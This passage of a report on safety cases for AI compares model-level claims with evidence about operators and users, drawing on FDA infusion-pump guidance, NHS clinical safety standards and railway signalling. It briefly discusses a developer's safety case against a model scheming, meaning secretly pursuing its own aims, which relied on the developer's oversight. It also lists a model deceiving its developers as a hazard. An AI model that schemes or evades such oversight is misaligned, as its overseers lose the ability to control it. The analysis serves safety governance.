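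The footnote is still right that the setting contributes to the harm, but this matters less when most settings are alike. Companies that buy a coding agent generally give it a command line and access to their files, because it is of little use without them. If nearly every operator supplies what the model lacks, pointing out that the model lacks it does little to support a developer's safety case. For an agent, the general-purpose module should therefore include claims about what the model does with ordinary tools and an ordinary task, as well as what it knows.

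### Arguments for looking beyond the model

A model often lacks the information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, illustrate this with phishing, in which criminals trick people into opening malicious files or links. The email may only remind someone of a deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The attachment is malicious, but the model never receives it. To prevent such emails, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write any emails, including legitimate marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. Whoever hosts the model can also look back over an account's hundreds of requests, which reveal more than any single one.

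Their argument is mainly about misuse. They accept that some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are wrong however they are used. They also leave harm from relying on faulty medical advice outside the essay's scope, and say that studying models makes sense for understanding it. The essay therefore offers less support than its title suggests for including patients or pharmacists in a safety case.

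It also predates today's agents. An agent that builds a fake login page, writes the email and sends it has the context that a chatbot lacked, so its developer can reasonably train it to refuse. An attacker can still divide the work among several accounts so that each request looks harmless. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replies that some measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that deciding which takes skill. The York structure has a place for both kinds of measure.

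Research on accidents gives a more general reason to look beyond the model. Safety scientists call safety an "emergent" property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) stress in *Unsafe at any AUC* that an accident can happen even when every part works as specified, and they count people, incentives and management among the parts. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model sorts cases into categories.) On this view, benchmark scores are test results for one component, the model, so a safety case needs them but cannot rest on them alone.

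One example in the York proposal is the Boeing 737 MAX 8, for which Boeing treated a safety claim as universal when its evidence came from one setting. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence that it was safe in the airliner. The airliner's version had important differences that Boeing did not explain to pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

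In another example, a health-care model misdirected care without malfunctioning. It selected high-risk patients for extra care, using the cost of their past treatment as a measure of how ill they were. In the United States, less money is spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and would have done so even if it had predicted cost perfectly.

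Because safety emerges from the whole system, evidence about a model cannot be sufficient. This does not settle who should write the rest of the argument, or whether a developer could foresee what will happen in thousands of other organizations. Kroll and colleagues also reject the question of catastrophic risk "from AI", so they do not address the harms for which universal claims are most useful.

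### Whether strong systems need organizational arguments

Feakins and colleagues focus their criticism on the developer's own organization, objecting that frontier safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished. Engineers make an aircraft safe by reducing its risks throughout the design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the argument that it is safe to fly. In their view, a developer that only tests a finished model and finds nothing alarming has left out most of a safety case. They would include earlier decisions, such as what to leave out of the training data, and a record of who accepted the residual risk (the risk left after all safety measures).

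Feakins and colleagues' outline covers two hazards: a model that deceives its developers, and a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, they divide the controls by stage of the model's life into development, deployment and post-deployment, with no separate branch for the companies that run the model. So they make a stronger case for including the developer's managers than for including its customers.

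Feakins and colleagues also accuse researchers at AISI of getting the role of organizations backwards. They say that *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) implies that arguments about organizational and training culture are relevant only for "low-capability systems". The phrase "low-capability systems" is a quotation, but "only" is their own reading, and the AISI paper's abstract contains no such restriction. Three of the paper's four writers also contributed to a companion post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues), which describes safety cases as most useful, for now, for decisions inside companies. One of its examples is a response team that consults the safety case after someone shares on social media a way to get around the safeguards.

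The announcement of the cyber template is more relevant. AISI wanted to add arguments about safety culture and staff training for "a current system", and said only that stronger systems would need more complex arguments. This is compatible with a weaker view than the one Feakins and colleagues attack. Good management and poor results on capability tests might together be enough to justify releasing a weak model, while for a strong model good management might be necessary but insufficient.

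Feakins and colleagues have the better argument on the substance. If a model is incapable of serious harm, even a careless company can release it without causing a catastrophe. Once the developer relies on safeguards, somebody has to maintain them, watch for failures and be willing to restrict a profitable product. The organization therefore matters more as it becomes harder to argue that the model is incapable of serious harm.

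### The case for stopping at the model

A developer can retrain its model, test it and withdraw it from its own servers, but it cannot set staffing levels in a clinic or find out how a school supervises its pupils. Barrett and colleagues put the number of downstream deployers of general-purpose AI in the millions, so almost any claim a developer made about all of them would be an assumption. The developer also could not list every hazard of a model with open-ended uses, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues acknowledge.

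The York structure partly answers this objection by allowing a separate system module for each service, so the party with access to the users can supply the evidence about them. But the structure does not assign the modules to particular organizations, and a developer that opens its model to the public does not know how many system modules there should be.

Another advantage of universal claims is that they still hold when the setting changes. In August 2024, AISI could still write that existing models lacked the abilities needed for risks such as irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough.

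Barrett and colleagues tested the alternative in a 12-week exercise. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims. Barrett's team imagined a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots to work beside people and wants a Gemini-based agent to write the robots' software. They then tried to build DeepMind's case into RobotCorp's. The attempt failed, partly because DeepMind's case covered only use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight of the model. As the team wrote, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". The thresholds also differed, since the team took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. There were also unresolved objections to DeepMind's argument itself.

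DeepMind's case was nominally an inability argument, but it depended on controls, so it was of little use elsewhere. If it had held without Google's oversight, RobotCorp could have adopted it. Barrett and colleagues agree that a genuine inability case would be very useful to customers, but expect such arguments to fail for the most capable systems. The York structure allows universal claims, so a developer can add evidence about operators without giving one up. Where no universal claim is true, a safety case that covers only the model gives customers nothing they can use in their own.

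The objection from catastrophic harm is harder to answer, because a single bad operator could cause a catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 organizations run a dangerous model, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a lapse that leads to a catastrophe. If the lapses are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To bring this down to 1 per cent, every operator would have to reduce its chance to about one in 100,000.

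The York structure does not solve this problem. A system module covers a service only if someone chooses to write one, and a reckless or malicious operator is unlikely to do so. Only the general-purpose module applies to everyone. For harms on this scale, either that module has to be sufficient by itself or the developer has to restrict who gets the model. System modules are more useful against ordinary harms. If one pharmacy runs its chat window badly, the damage falls mainly on its own customers, and a good system module at another pharmacy still protects the people there.

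A wide boundary can also help a developer shift blame or hide a weak model behind promises about what others will do. RobotCorp's team could not make a safety case for the coding agent as first proposed. It then widened the system to include the company's software development process, how the company learns from experience and the robots' surroundings, and added new controls there. This made the argument feasible, but there was little evidence that the controls would work, so the team changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence. A company under pressure to launch could widen the system in the same way but still use the safety case to decide whether to deploy.

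Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the appeal of a narrow boundary. If safety were a property of models, a company would be liable only when its model failed to meet a guarantee. Responsibility is much harder to allocate when other parties share it. But developers can shift blame under a narrow boundary too. Kroll and colleagues complain that much current work on AI safety ends up "laundering responsibility" to front-line developers and consumers.

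Habli and colleagues rely on traceability, which lets a reader follow each risk from the harm to the requirement and the evidence. This makes an unsupported promise about operators easier to find, but it does not stop a developer from relying on one. A stricter rule would require the developer to first estimate the risk assuming operators do none of what they promise, and then show how much each promise is supposed to reduce it. A reviewer could then see how much of the safety case depends on those promises.

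Someone also has to accept the residual risk. Feakins and colleagues assign this to a "risk owner", who decides whether to accept a risk or spend more on reducing it. A hospital can be the risk owner for its own service, and a developer for its model. But neither is an obvious owner for the combined risk from thousands of services, and the York structure does not include one.

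## Infusion pumps: evidence about users and interfaces

The York structure is untried as a whole, but since 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been asking makers of infusion pumps for a safety case with evidence about users. The FDA decides whether a new pump may go on sale. An infusion pump delivers drugs, nutrients or other fluids into a patient's body at a set rate. A nurse usually programs it through a small screen, and some patients run their own pumps at home.

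### Why the FDA asked for safety cases

The FDA's *White Paper* (2010), which launched a programme to improve infusion pumps, counted about 56,000 reports of adverse events between 2005 and 2009. Companies recalled pumps 87 times in those years, and 14 of the recalls were in the most serious class, in which using the device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010), a trade press article, put the deaths among the reported events at more than 500. A report does not prove that the pump caused the harm, and the figures cannot be used to calculate an error rate because they do not include the infusions that went well.

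The most common problems involved software, user interfaces, and mechanical or electrical parts. One pump occasionally registered a single press of the zero key as two, which would turn 10 millilitres an hour into 100. On other pumps, the screen did not make clear whether to enter the patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. If a pump uses kilograms and a nurse enters 154 for a patient who weighs 154 pounds (70 kilograms), a dose based on weight will be 2.2 times the correct dose.

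The FDA accepted that user error might have caused some events, but concluded that many came from poor design, which can itself lead users into error. It did not publish the share that involved interfaces. The conclusion still affects who has to supply evidence. A manufacturer that blames the nurse for entering a weight in pounds instead of kilograms can write "users enter the correct weight" into its safety case as an assumption. If the screen's design makes that mistake likely, the manufacturer has created the hazard and has to show how it has addressed it.

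Until 2010, the agency mostly responded to faulty pumps case by case, and many of the same problems kept coming back. It published draft guidance for manufacturers that April and the final version in December 2014.

### What the pump guidance asks for

The FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), which the agency still listed as final in September 2026, recommends that manufacturers submit a safety case with an application to sell a new or modified pump. They may use another approach to meet the legal requirement, which is to show that the pump is as safe and effective as one already on the market. That comparison is weak evidence of safety if nurses have been making mistakes with the older pump too.

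The FDA defines the "infusion pump system" broadly, to include the pump, its tubing and accessories, any network it connects to, the patient, the environment and the user. The manufacturer is still responsible only for its own product, but it has to show how the product performs with those patients and users in that environment. The frontier templates, by contrast, place customers outside the system.

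The safety case has to cover four hazards: a wrong dose or rate, the wrong drug, contamination, and physical injury such as an electric shock. The manufacturer traces each hazard back to its possible causes, and the FDA lists examples, including many that involve users:

- A nurse pauses the pump and forgets to restart it.
- Background noise or repeated false alarms lead staff to miss or ignore a real one.
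- The pump's dose limits do not suit the current treatment, so staff bypass them.
- Warnings appear so often that nobody reads them.
- A child or a pet disconnects a pump at home.

Some of these hazards exist even when the pump works as specified. Others come from its safety features, so the manufacturer also has to consider what happens if an alarm sounds too late or for no reason.

The kettle example assumed that its list of hazards was complete. The FDA recommends that manufacturers argue for this separately, by describing how they searched for hazards and why the search was thorough enough. Its reviewers also compare safety cases with reports about pumps already in use, so a manufacturer cannot easily rule out an error by nurses if hospitals keep reporting it.

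Some evidence about the manufacturer's organization comes from outside the safety case. The FDA may inspect a factory before clearing a pump for sale, because recalls and complaints suggested that some companies had inadequate quality systems. An inspector can check whether staff follow a written procedure, whereas under the cyber template the procedure itself counts as evidence.

### From intended users to a final test

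In its pump guidance, the FDA also asks for a report on a test with users. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes how to prepare and run such a test. Human factors engineering means designing equipment around what people can do and are likely to do. The FDA still listed the 2016 guidance as final in April 2026 and intends a later draft to complement it.

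The manufacturer begins by describing the intended users, the places where they will use the device, and its interface. Users include the people who install, clean and repair the device. Some patients who manage their own diabetes have poor eyesight or little feeling in their fingers because of the disease. Users may be in a room that is dark, noisy or full of similar devices, or in a moving ambulance. The interface is everything the user sees, hears or touches, including the packaging, the instructions and the training.

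Next, the manufacturer looks for possible use errors. A use error is something a user does, or fails to do, that differs from what the manufacturer expected, leads to a result the user did not expect, and causes or could cause harm. Device failure cannot be the only cause of that result. The user does not have to be at fault. The definition excludes "abnormal use", such as sabotage or recklessness that no reasonable interface design could prevent. The manufacturer must still consider foreseeable misuse, including use by people the device was not intended for.

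One method is to divide the use of the device into steps. For a blood glucose meter, the FDA lists seven, from inserting a test strip to deciding what to do about the result. For each step, analysts ask what mistakes people could make, why they would make them and what harm could follow. Analysts often fail to predict use errors on paper, so they also study complaints about similar devices, watch people use those devices at work, and try out early versions with users.

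The manufacturer then identifies the critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. The FDA bases this choice on severity because the probability of a use error is very difficult to determine. A pump maker therefore doesn't have to guess how often nurses will enter a patient's weight in pounds, since the possible overdose is reason enough to test the task. The misuse templates, by contrast, multiply the severity of harm by probabilities that experts have to estimate.

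The best measure against use errors is to change the design so that the error becomes impossible or unlikely, for example with a connector that does not fit the wrong tube. The next best is a protective measure in the device, such as an alarm or a warning screen before a dangerous step. Written warnings and training are the least preferred, because people forget their training and may not have the manual at hand. If users make a serious error in the final test, the manufacturer has to provide new test data showing that its change works, even if the change is only to the instructions or training.

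The final test is normally simulated, for example with a dummy in place of a patient. At least 15 people from each group of users take part, so testing a pump for both nurses and patients requires at least 30. Participants must resemble the real users and, with rare exceptions, may not be the manufacturer's employees. They use the finished design and perform every critical task without help from the test staff. If real users would receive training, participants receive similar training, then wait about an hour or more before the test so that they have time to forget some of it. Observers record errors and near misses, then ask each participant what went wrong.

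In one of the FDA's invented examples, three participants start to flush a pump's tubing while it is still connected to the patient. In interviews, they say the options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no error report the same confusion. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the mistake.

The FDA does not require an error-free test. In another example, several people skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger for a glucose test. They have read the warning and know the infection risk, but one explains, "that's just not how I do it". Further redesign would probably not change this, and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk, so the FDA would accept the residual risk.

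### What 15 participants can show

If a proportion *p* of users make an error, and each of *n* participants performs the task once, the probability that at least one of them makes it is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With 15 participants, an error that 10 per cent of users make has a 79 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of appearing at least once, compared with 14 per cent for an error that 1 per cent make. The last column of the table gives the number of people affected if a billion users each performed the task once.

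| Users who make the error | Chance that 15 participants reveal it | People affected among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 200 million |
| 10% | 79% | 100 million |
| 1% | 14% | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 1 million |
| 0.001% | 0.015% | 10,000 |

If none of 15 participants makes the error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence (the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.05). To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of users make the error, a manufacturer would need to test 299 participants and see no errors. To show that fewer than one user in 100,000 makes it, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 participants, again with no errors.

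The FDA bases its minimum on a 2003 study by Faulkner, who observed 60 people using a piece of software. Samples of 15 people found 97 per cent of the known problems on average, and at least 90 per cent every time. But those percentages cover only known problems, and even a test with 60 people would more likely than not miss an error that one user in 100 makes. The FDA acknowledges that users differ greatly in how likely they are to run into a problem, and that the test is not designed to measure how often errors occur.

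The test is better suited to finding faults in a design. Suppose three of 15 participants misread a screen, and none of another 15 does so after a redesign. If the true rate were still 20 per cent, the chance of a clean second test would be only about 4 per cent, so the redesign has probably helped. But even if it had only halved the rate to 10 per cent, the chance would be 21 per cent. The manufacturer can say that it looked for misleading features, corrected those it found and checked the corrections, but not that fewer than one user in 100 will make a mistake.

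Such a test is usually a reasonable basis for selling a pump to trained nurses, who can notice and correct some errors. For a product with a billion users, the same test could still show that a button is confusing or that most people misunderstand a message. But it would be wrong to claim in a safety case, on this evidence, that a dangerous misunderstanding was rare, because "rare" could mean many millions of people.

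### How nurses give infusions in practice

A simulated test also depends on the manufacturer knowing what the work is like. *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020), the intensive care study that Habli and colleagues cite, describes in detail a 20-bed English unit that was considering more automation. Nurses there sometimes gave drugs before a doctor had written the prescription. The study used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which maps the activities in a piece of work and how variation in one affects the others.

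Nurses, doctors, pharmacists and safety specialists met roughly once a month from September 2018 to May 2019 and walked through the process on the ward. They mapped 38 activities, from ordering a drug to recording that the patient has received it. Staff varied in how thoroughly they double-checked each other's work, and they sometimes used a vein at a site with early signs of infection. Furniss and colleagues trace this variation to problems such as conflicting rules or more work than staff can handle, and do not treat it as right or wrong in itself.

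These departures from the official procedure give a manufacturer better test scenarios than the procedure itself. If every nurse in a test started with a neat prescription, the manufacturer would not learn whether the pump is easy to program from spoken instructions during an emergency. But the study covers a single unit, the clinicians on its team were describing their own practice, and it does not measure how often each departure occurred.

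*Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (Lyons, Furniss and colleagues, 2018) covers 2,008 infusions at 16 National Health Service trusts, the organizations that run public hospitals in England. Trained observers compared each infusion with the prescription and local rules. They found errors in 11.5 per cent of infusions and lesser discrepancies, such as a missing label, in 53 per cent. They considered errors potentially harmful in only 23 infusions, or 1.1 per cent, and judged none likely to cause lasting harm. At that rate, if 15 nurses each set up one infusion, the chance of seeing even one potentially harmful error would be only 16 per cent.

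Some departures helped patients or saved time, but some well-intended ones were unsafe. In one case, a doctor had prescribed an antibiotic to run over three hours because the patient's kidneys were weak. The nurses assumed the three-hour duration was a mistake and gave the drug over three to five minutes, as they usually did. They had not read the patient's notes, which explained the slow infusion.

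The hospitals had already bought "smart" pumps, which compare the programmed rate with limits stored in a drug library, to prevent some of these errors. But errors occurred in 10.3 per cent of infusions with smart pumps and 10.8 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lyons and colleagues did not assign pumps at random, so staff may have used the smart ones for more difficult infusions. Smart pumps also cannot detect errors that their data don't cover, such as a missing prescription, and in 67 cases staff had not used the drug library or had used it incorrectly.

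Error rates ranged from 2.7 per cent at one trust to 24.4 per cent at another. Part of this range may reflect how strictly each pair of observers judged, since they usually worked at the hospitals they were studying. Even so, a manufacturer could not assume that one hospital's rate applied to the rest. It can show that nurses in general can use its pump, but each hospital has to find out how its own staff use it, which is one reason hospitals have their own safety duties.

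### A trial in a working service

The FDA recommends testing under real conditions when a simulation would leave out too much. For example, people who can operate a home dialysis machine in a conference room might struggle with it at home. A simulated test should come first, to catch obvious faults before patients use the device. In clinical trials, participants usually receive different training and closer supervision than ordinary users, which can make a device look easier to use than it is.

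A recent trial of AI in Swedish breast cancer screening shows what evidence from a working service can add. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms, or breast X-rays, read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, according to the news site ecancer.

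These figures describe radiologists and software working together. If radiologists had ignored the software's good advice or followed its bad advice, the results would have reflected it, even if nobody had listed it as a hazard. The trial also compares the new service with the old one, whereas the FDA's simulated test normally has no comparison group. A screening service could therefore use the trial to support a claim that patients are at least as well protected as before. But if detection had become worse, the overall figures would not have shown whether the cause was the software, the screen or the radiologists' habits. Interviews after a simulated test are better for finding the cause.

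Rare outcomes are hard to measure even in a trial of this size. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, some of which screening may have missed, were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. A hospital with another AI system, or with less experienced radiologists, would need its own reasons to expect the same benefit.

### A product without one intended use

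The screening trial had one task and a clear measure of success, but a company that releases a general-purpose model has neither. It also cannot begin by describing its intended users, as a pump maker does. It can still start from critical tasks, such as asking how much of a medicine to take or letting an agent delete files. Choosing tasks by severity alone will not shorten the list much, because mistakes in many subjects could cause serious harm. The company would also have to find out which dangerous tasks people often bring to the model.

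Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Testing fifteen people from each of 100 groups would take 1,500 participants, a small number for a company with a billion customers. Deciding which groups and tasks to include is harder. Records of conversations can help, and the company can also use them to find problems far too rare to appear in any laboratory test. But the records don't show what happens after a conversation ends. The conversation with the pharmacy's warfarin customer would look like a success because nothing in it shows what she left out.

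The FDA's order of preference is easier to transfer to AI. A line under a chat window telling people to check important answers is close to a written warning, the weakest kind of measure. A required question, like the pharmacy's about other medicines, is stronger because the customer cannot overlook it. A developer that relies on such a line should have to show that people read it and act on it, as a pump maker would.

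A developer can test its own chatbot's interface with users, but it would have to require other companies to test the interfaces they build as a condition of using its model. User testing also cannot replace red-teaming in a safety case about misuse, because participants trying to use a product correctly reveal little about people trying to cause harm.

Updates are harder to handle for a model than for a pump. When a manufacturer changes part of a device, the FDA allows it to retest only the tasks that the change affects. A manufacturer that redesigns a pump's alarm screen can usually identify those tasks. Retraining a model may change its answers to almost any question, so the developer would have to retest all the critical tasks or show why the old results still hold. It could keep a panel of users to try those tasks before each release.

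## Hospital software and railway signalling: separate cases for maker and operator

For most hospital software, the English National Health Service (NHS) expects the manufacturer to write a safety case about the product and the hospital to write another about using it with its own staff and patients. The manufacturer follows a standard called DCB0129, and the hospital follows DCB0160. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates the standards to 2009 and their current versions to 2018. Railway signalling engineers may divide the safety argument among three cases. In both industries, one organization sets conditions of use that the next has to meet, and an AI developer and its customers might share a safety case in the same way.

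### What the manufacturer and the hospital produce

Each organization appoints a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, and keeps a hazard log. The log lists how the software could harm a patient, the possible causes, the measures against them and the remaining risk. Each organization then writes a clinical safety case report, which summarizes the evidence and argues that the software is safe enough. The manufacturer can give the same report to every customer, but each hospital has to write its own, so a product bought by 100 hospitals should have 101 reports.

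Suppose a prescribing system lists drugs alphabetically, and a hurried doctor selects the drug below the one she wants. The manufacturer can put more space between the names and show her the drug and dose again before she signs. It cannot decide which drugs appear on a particular hospital's list, or whether temporary doctors get training before their first night shift. Its report therefore lists measures for these as "transferred risk control measures", which the hospital has to assess and put in place. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, reminds hospitals that they have a right to see the manufacturer's report and should ask for any transferred measures.

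The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, written under DCB0129, identifies 34 possible hazards and classes nine of them as implementation issues. It has a separate section for hazards that it transfers to the implementers.

The two standards cover harm to patients but not to staff. They do not apply to software inside a physical device, such as an insulin pump, or to a standalone program that is itself a medical device and not part of a larger health IT system. Makers of medical devices follow an international standard, ISO 14971, which requires them to disclose residual risks but lets them keep their other risk documents private. A hospital may therefore have a right to see the manufacturer's safety argument for a program that is part of its records system, but not for a similar program that runs separately on a tablet.

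### AI that writes up consultations

Some hospitals already apply the two standards to products built on language models, such as "ambient scribes", which listen to a consultation, transcribe it and draft notes or a letter. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* says a hospital should obtain the supplier's DCB0129 report, complete its own DCB0160 documents, and have users approve each output before anyone acts on it. The hazards include gaps in the notes, accents that the software transcribes badly, and a patient's hypothetical remark recorded as a confirmed diagnosis. The hospital should also collect and analyse its own monitoring data, independently of the manufacturer's.

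A scribe's safety depends largely on the user's review. A log entry showing that a doctor clicked "approve" is poor evidence that she read the note. A hospital could test its doctors' review rather than assume it works. With patients' consent, it could record a sample of consultations, compare the approved notes with the recordings, and count the errors that remain.

The rules for medical devices do not cover every scribe. The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), explains which ones count in its guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). A product that only transcribes and summarizes a conversation for a clinician to review is not a device. One that suggests diagnoses is a device, and so is a plain scribe whose maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis". The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) expressed concern, arguing that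 scribes do more than transcribe because they use generative AI to interpret and prioritize what people say. Until the guidance was published, suppliers had to register their scribes in the lowest class of medical device to join the NHS's list of suppliers.

If a scribe falls outside the device rules, its maker has no duty under them to monitor it after sale. The two NHS standards therefore matter more, but suppliers on NHS England's list certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. In August 2026, The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* described concerns among clinicians and patients' representatives that the tools had arrived without a safety net.

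### How often both safety cases exist

Most digital products in English hospitals have no documented safety case from either the maker or the operator. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organizations in February and March 2025. They asked how many digital health products each organization used and how many had a safety case report under each standard. By June, 204 had replied, and the 178 that gave a total reported 14,747 products between them. A product used by ten hospitals counts ten times, because each hospital needs its own report.

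| Reports on file | Share of products | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and hospital's | 17.3% | 1,612 of 9,292 |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% | 746 of 8,560 |
| Hospital's only | 4.6% | 415 of 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 5,982 of 8,536 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because some organizations did not answer every question. In the median organization, 25.6 per cent of products had both reports. Thirteen organizations had both reports for every product they used, and the most products any of them used was 50.

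About a quarter of products had a manufacturer's report, and roughly a third of those had no report from the hospital. For these products, the manufacturer may have passed on conditions of use, but nobody recorded whether the hospital met them. Of the products with a hospital's report, about one in five had no report from the manufacturer, so the hospital had no documented list of conditions to follow.

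These figures are uncertain. The organizations reported on themselves and understood the question differently: three hospital trusts listed only three products each, while another listed 1,115. Some may have done the work but lost the records. Two of the four researchers also sell clinical safety services. On the other hand, the study may make the hospitals look better than they are, because it counted reports without assessing their quality. Oskrochi and colleagues know of reports that hospitals copied from elsewhere without adapting them, or never updated. The study also did not examine whether products with both reports harm fewer patients.

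Some of the written replies help explain the gaps. One organization does not ask for the manufacturer's report when it buys software, because it says suppliers should provide it by default. It does not record whether they do. Another reviews its older systems only after a serious incident or when they are developed further. Clinical safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, yet they may have to tell senior managers to delay a launch.

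Enforcement is also weak, and no central body monitors compliance. Oskrochi and colleagues call compliance a legal requirement, but NHS England says the current duty is to "have regard to" the standards. Recent laws allow future versions of the standards to bind both hospitals and IT suppliers.

NHS England is now reviewing both standards, partly because they do not deal adequately with AI. Between January and July 2025 it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups wanted to keep mandatory requirements, and many participants wanted stricter ones for high-risk products. Participants said that the standards failed to cover AI governance and cooperation between organizations, among other things, and that the current means of enforcement were insufficient. The NHS's official entry for DCB0160, *Clinical Risk Management*, gave 11 September 2026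 as the closing date for a public consultation.

### Three safety cases on the railway

Signalling engineers have a stricter way of passing conditions on. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, publishes their standard, *EN 50129* (2026), which replaced the 2018 edition in May. The standard distinguishes generic products, generic applications and specific applications.

An axle counter is an example of how the three fit together. The device counts the wheels entering and leaving a stretch of track, and reports the track clear when the two numbers match. After a fault, staff have to reset it. If a train is standing on the track at that moment, the device may report the track clear.

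The device's manufacturer writes the generic product case, which shows that the device counts correctly within stated limits. The case cannot prevent a careless reset, so the manufacturer includes a condition that anyone resetting the device must first make sure the track is empty.

A signalling company then uses the device in a standard design for small stations and writes the generic application case. In its design, the track still shows as occupied after a reset until one train has passed through slowly. This removes most of the danger. The company passes on the rest as a new condition that signallers and drivers must follow a set procedure for the slow train.

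The specific application case covers one station. The project team shows that the design fits the station's track layout, that the railway's rule book contains the procedure, and that the local signallers have practised it.

Each of these requirements is a "safety-related application condition". *Safety-Related Application Conditions* (Bitsch, Feucht and Gough, 2009) defines such conditions as demands that people must observe when they use a safety-related system or part of one. Whoever writes the next safety case must either show that each condition in the earlier ones is met or carry it forward. The next writer must therefore address a condition about signallers even if the people who wrote it have no contact with signallers.

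Ireland's Commission for Railway Regulation (CRR) accepts generic cases as support, but only the specific case can justify authorization. Under this rule, a frontier developer's safety case for its model would be a generic product case. It could save every customer much work, but it could not by itself justify putting the model into service anywhere.

Application conditions also cause problems when there are too many of them or they are vague. Bitsch and Gough (2012), in *Safety-related Application Conditions*, describe them as a "tight line between safety and effort", and link their growing importance to signalling systems whose parts come from different suppliers. A supplier has a motive to write too many, since each one moves some responsibility to the customer. A station manager cannot prove a vague condition such as "staff are competent", so a more useful one would require every signaller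 to have passed a reset exercise in the past year.

Car makers face the same problem in reverse with parts like the electric motor that McDermid and colleagues describe. Such a part is a "safety element out of context" under ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard. The supplier makes assumptions about the car and designs the part to suit them. For the motor, one assumption might be that the brakes can hold the car if the motor suddenly turns at full power. The car maker later checks this assumption against the real car. If it is false, somebody has to change the motor or the car, or show that the difference does not matter.

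Like the motor supplier, a frontier developer has to guess the setting in which its product will be used. But the supplier's customers are car makers with their own safety engineers, while many companies that buy access to a model have nobody who would check the developer's assumptions.

### A triage product with three conditions of use

An invented example shows what the model's developer, the product's maker and a hospital would have to do. A company builds a triage product on a frontier model and sells it to the emergency department of an English hospital. Patients describe their symptoms on a tablet in the waiting room. The software asks further questions and suggests one of five levels of urgency, which a triage nurse accepts or changes. The software is part of the hospital's electronic records system, so both NHS standards apply. It is also a medical device, because it is meant to help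 decide who needs treatment first.

The developer tested its model on written case histories and found that it rates urgency well from a complete history, but often rates it wrongly when the patient's age, medicines or possible pregnancy are missing. The company has tested the whole product and knows that it sometimes rates a seriously ill patient's urgency too low. The developer and the company derive three conditions from these results.

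| Condition of use | Set by | Shown by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complete answers:** The model has the patient's age, medicines and possible pregnancy before it suggests a level. | Developer | Company, then hospital | Software tests; a trial with patients in a real waiting room; the hospital's records of patients who could not finish the questions |
| **Nurse's check:** A triage nurse assesses every patient and corrects wrong suggestions. | Company | Hospital | Staff rotas and waiting times; an exercise with deliberately wrong suggestions |
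| **Fixed version:** Nobody changes the model until the company and the hospital have repeated their tests. | Company | Developer, company and hospital | A contract that keeps the old version available; new test results; the version number in the hospital's log |

The company can meet most of the condition on complete answers by making the software wait until patients have finished. But in the waiting-room trial, 6 per cent of patients never finish, because they are in too much pain, cannot read the screen or do not know what medicines they take. No change to the software will bring that figure to zero. As on the railway, the company passes the rest of the condition to the hospital, which has to show that a receptionist notices these patients and takes them straight to a nurse.

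The condition on the nurse's check is the hardest to prove. A rota shows that a nurse was on duty, but not that she noticed the software's errors. In the exercise that tests this, nurses assess actors or written cases while the software makes some deliberately wrong suggestions, and observers count how many the nurses correct. The hospital has to run the exercise itself, because the result depends on its own staffing, noise and habits.

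The developer cannot verify either condition because it has no contract with the hospital and may not know the hospital exists. But it can require the company to get the hospital's results before switching the product on, and to send the developer a summary.

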